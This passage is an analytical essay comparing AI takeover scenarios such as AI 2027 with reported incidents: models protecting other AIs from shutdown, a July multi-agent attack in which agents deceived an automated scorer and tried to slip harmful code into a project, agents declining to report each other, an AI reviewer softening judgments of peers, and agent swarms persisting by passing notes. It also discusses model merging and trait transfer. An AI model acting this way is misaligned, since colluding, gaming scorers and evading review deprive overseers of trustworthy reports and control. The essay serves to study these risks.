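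The setting may have encouraged this behaviour. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a test in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. *AI 2027* also has a company called OpenBrain, so a model that knew the story might have recognised the plot and played its part. The models may also have been reluctant to destroy anything that nobody could restore. Repeating the test with a server that held an irreplaceable archive instead of an AI would help to separate this caution from loyalty to other AIs. Neither explanation makes the behaviour harmless, but loyalty would matter much more for the takeover stories.

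The July incident shows how hard the problem is to avoid. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One of its summaries described an agent's attempt to slip harmful code into a private project but didn't make clear that the attempt was malicious. A second Sol reviewer judged that the first might have been too harsh. METR caught no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out.

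Agents considered whether to tell humans about the cheating or the attack in only three to six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and none told them. This supports the pessimistic view that AIs won't expose each other unprompted. But some agents gave mundane reasons for not reporting, saying that it wasn't their task or that they had no one to tell. OpenAI could test these reasons by giving agents an easy way to report and telling them to use it.

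### What happens when engineers merge two models

Engineers already literally merge AI models, for example by averaging the weights of two models, number by number. The merged model can keep skills from both, and this takes far less computing power than training a new model.

A toy example shows when averaging two models' weights works. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two stored numbers. One model stores 1 and 6, and another stores 6 and 1, so both multiply by 6. Their average stores 3.5 and 3.5, so it multiplies by 12.25, unlike either model. Now suppose two models descend from a common ancestor, and training has changed only the second number. One stores 1 and 2, and the other stores 1 and 10. Their average stores 1 and 6, so it multiplies by 6, exactly halfway between 2 and 10.

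Simply averaging the weights of two separately trained large networks usually ruins both, because they may store the same skills in different places. Averaging works best for models that started from the same weights and haven't diverged much. Agent-4 and Deep-1 both descend from Agent-2, but months of different training make them poor candidates for averaging.

Even if averaging two models' parameters produced a working model, it would not carry out the weighted bargain that Wei Dai proposed. In the toy example, one model stores 1 and 6, the other stores 6 and 1, and both multiply by 6. An average that gives the first model 80 percent of the weight stores 2 and 5 and multiplies by 10. Giving a model's parameters a weight of 0.8 does not give its goals the same weight, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other for a real network.

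The other common method, distillation, trains one model on another's outputs. It needs only examples, so it can work between models with nothing else in common. It passes on skills and style well, but the examples show only what the teacher does in the situations they cover, not what it would do if it could get away with more. A student trained on Agent-4's work for OpenBrain might learn its research methods and its excuses without acquiring its goals. A student trained on two teachers may also copy one in some situations and the other in others, which would leave it with no consistent way to trade off their goals.

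A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers written by another model that preferred owls, and the trained model came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on the two models starting from the same or closely matched weights. If Deep-1 and Agent-4 met that condition, Deep-1 could pick up some of Agent-4's preferences by training on its outputs, perhaps without either AI noticing. This would be an accidental merger, unlike Consensus-1, which two rivals must choose and check.

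Today's methods for merging models are crude. That is only weak evidence about superintelligences, which might understand their own networks far better, but it does mean that the confident comparisons people sometimes draw with these methods are mistaken. Engineers merge models to combine abilities, and they judge the result by test scores.

### How far this is from the stories

| Step in the stories | Closest real result | What is missing |
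|---|---|---|
| Copies of one AI act as a group | About 1,200 agents, mostly one model, pooled their work | A goal that extends beyond the test |
| An AI protects the AI it should examine | Eight models protected others from shutdown | The same behaviour in ordinary work, as part of a plan |
| Rivals make a binding deal | Models write programs that respond to each other's code | A way to enforce the deal outside a game |
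| Two AIs become one | Engineers average the weights of related models | Control over the goals of the result |

In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, compared the incident with the known cases of AIs cheating on tests six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or found an answer file. She felt that the July incident was more than half of the way from those cases to a full takeover. She expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could corrupt the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, roughly as Agent-4 does.

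A reader listed the ways AIs might seize power by force, from engineered diseases to a robot coup, and doubted that most of them would be available so soon. Another reader replied that Cotra meant that only the first step, the hidden copies, would be possible in six months. I find her estimate persuasive about cooperation and scale but less so about goals. The July agents put great effort into deceiving an automated scorer and very little into deceiving people. Cotra accepts that they weren't playing a long game, though she thinks they easily could have done so if they had worried about human investigators.

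The agents also partly got around their short lives by passing on notes. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. The attack faded after a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR's investigation covered events only up to the next day, but Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that two later generations of agents continued the swarm's efforts. Notes can carry a project from one generation to the next, but each new agent still has to decide to take it up. Agent-4 avoids relying on that decision by building the next model itself.
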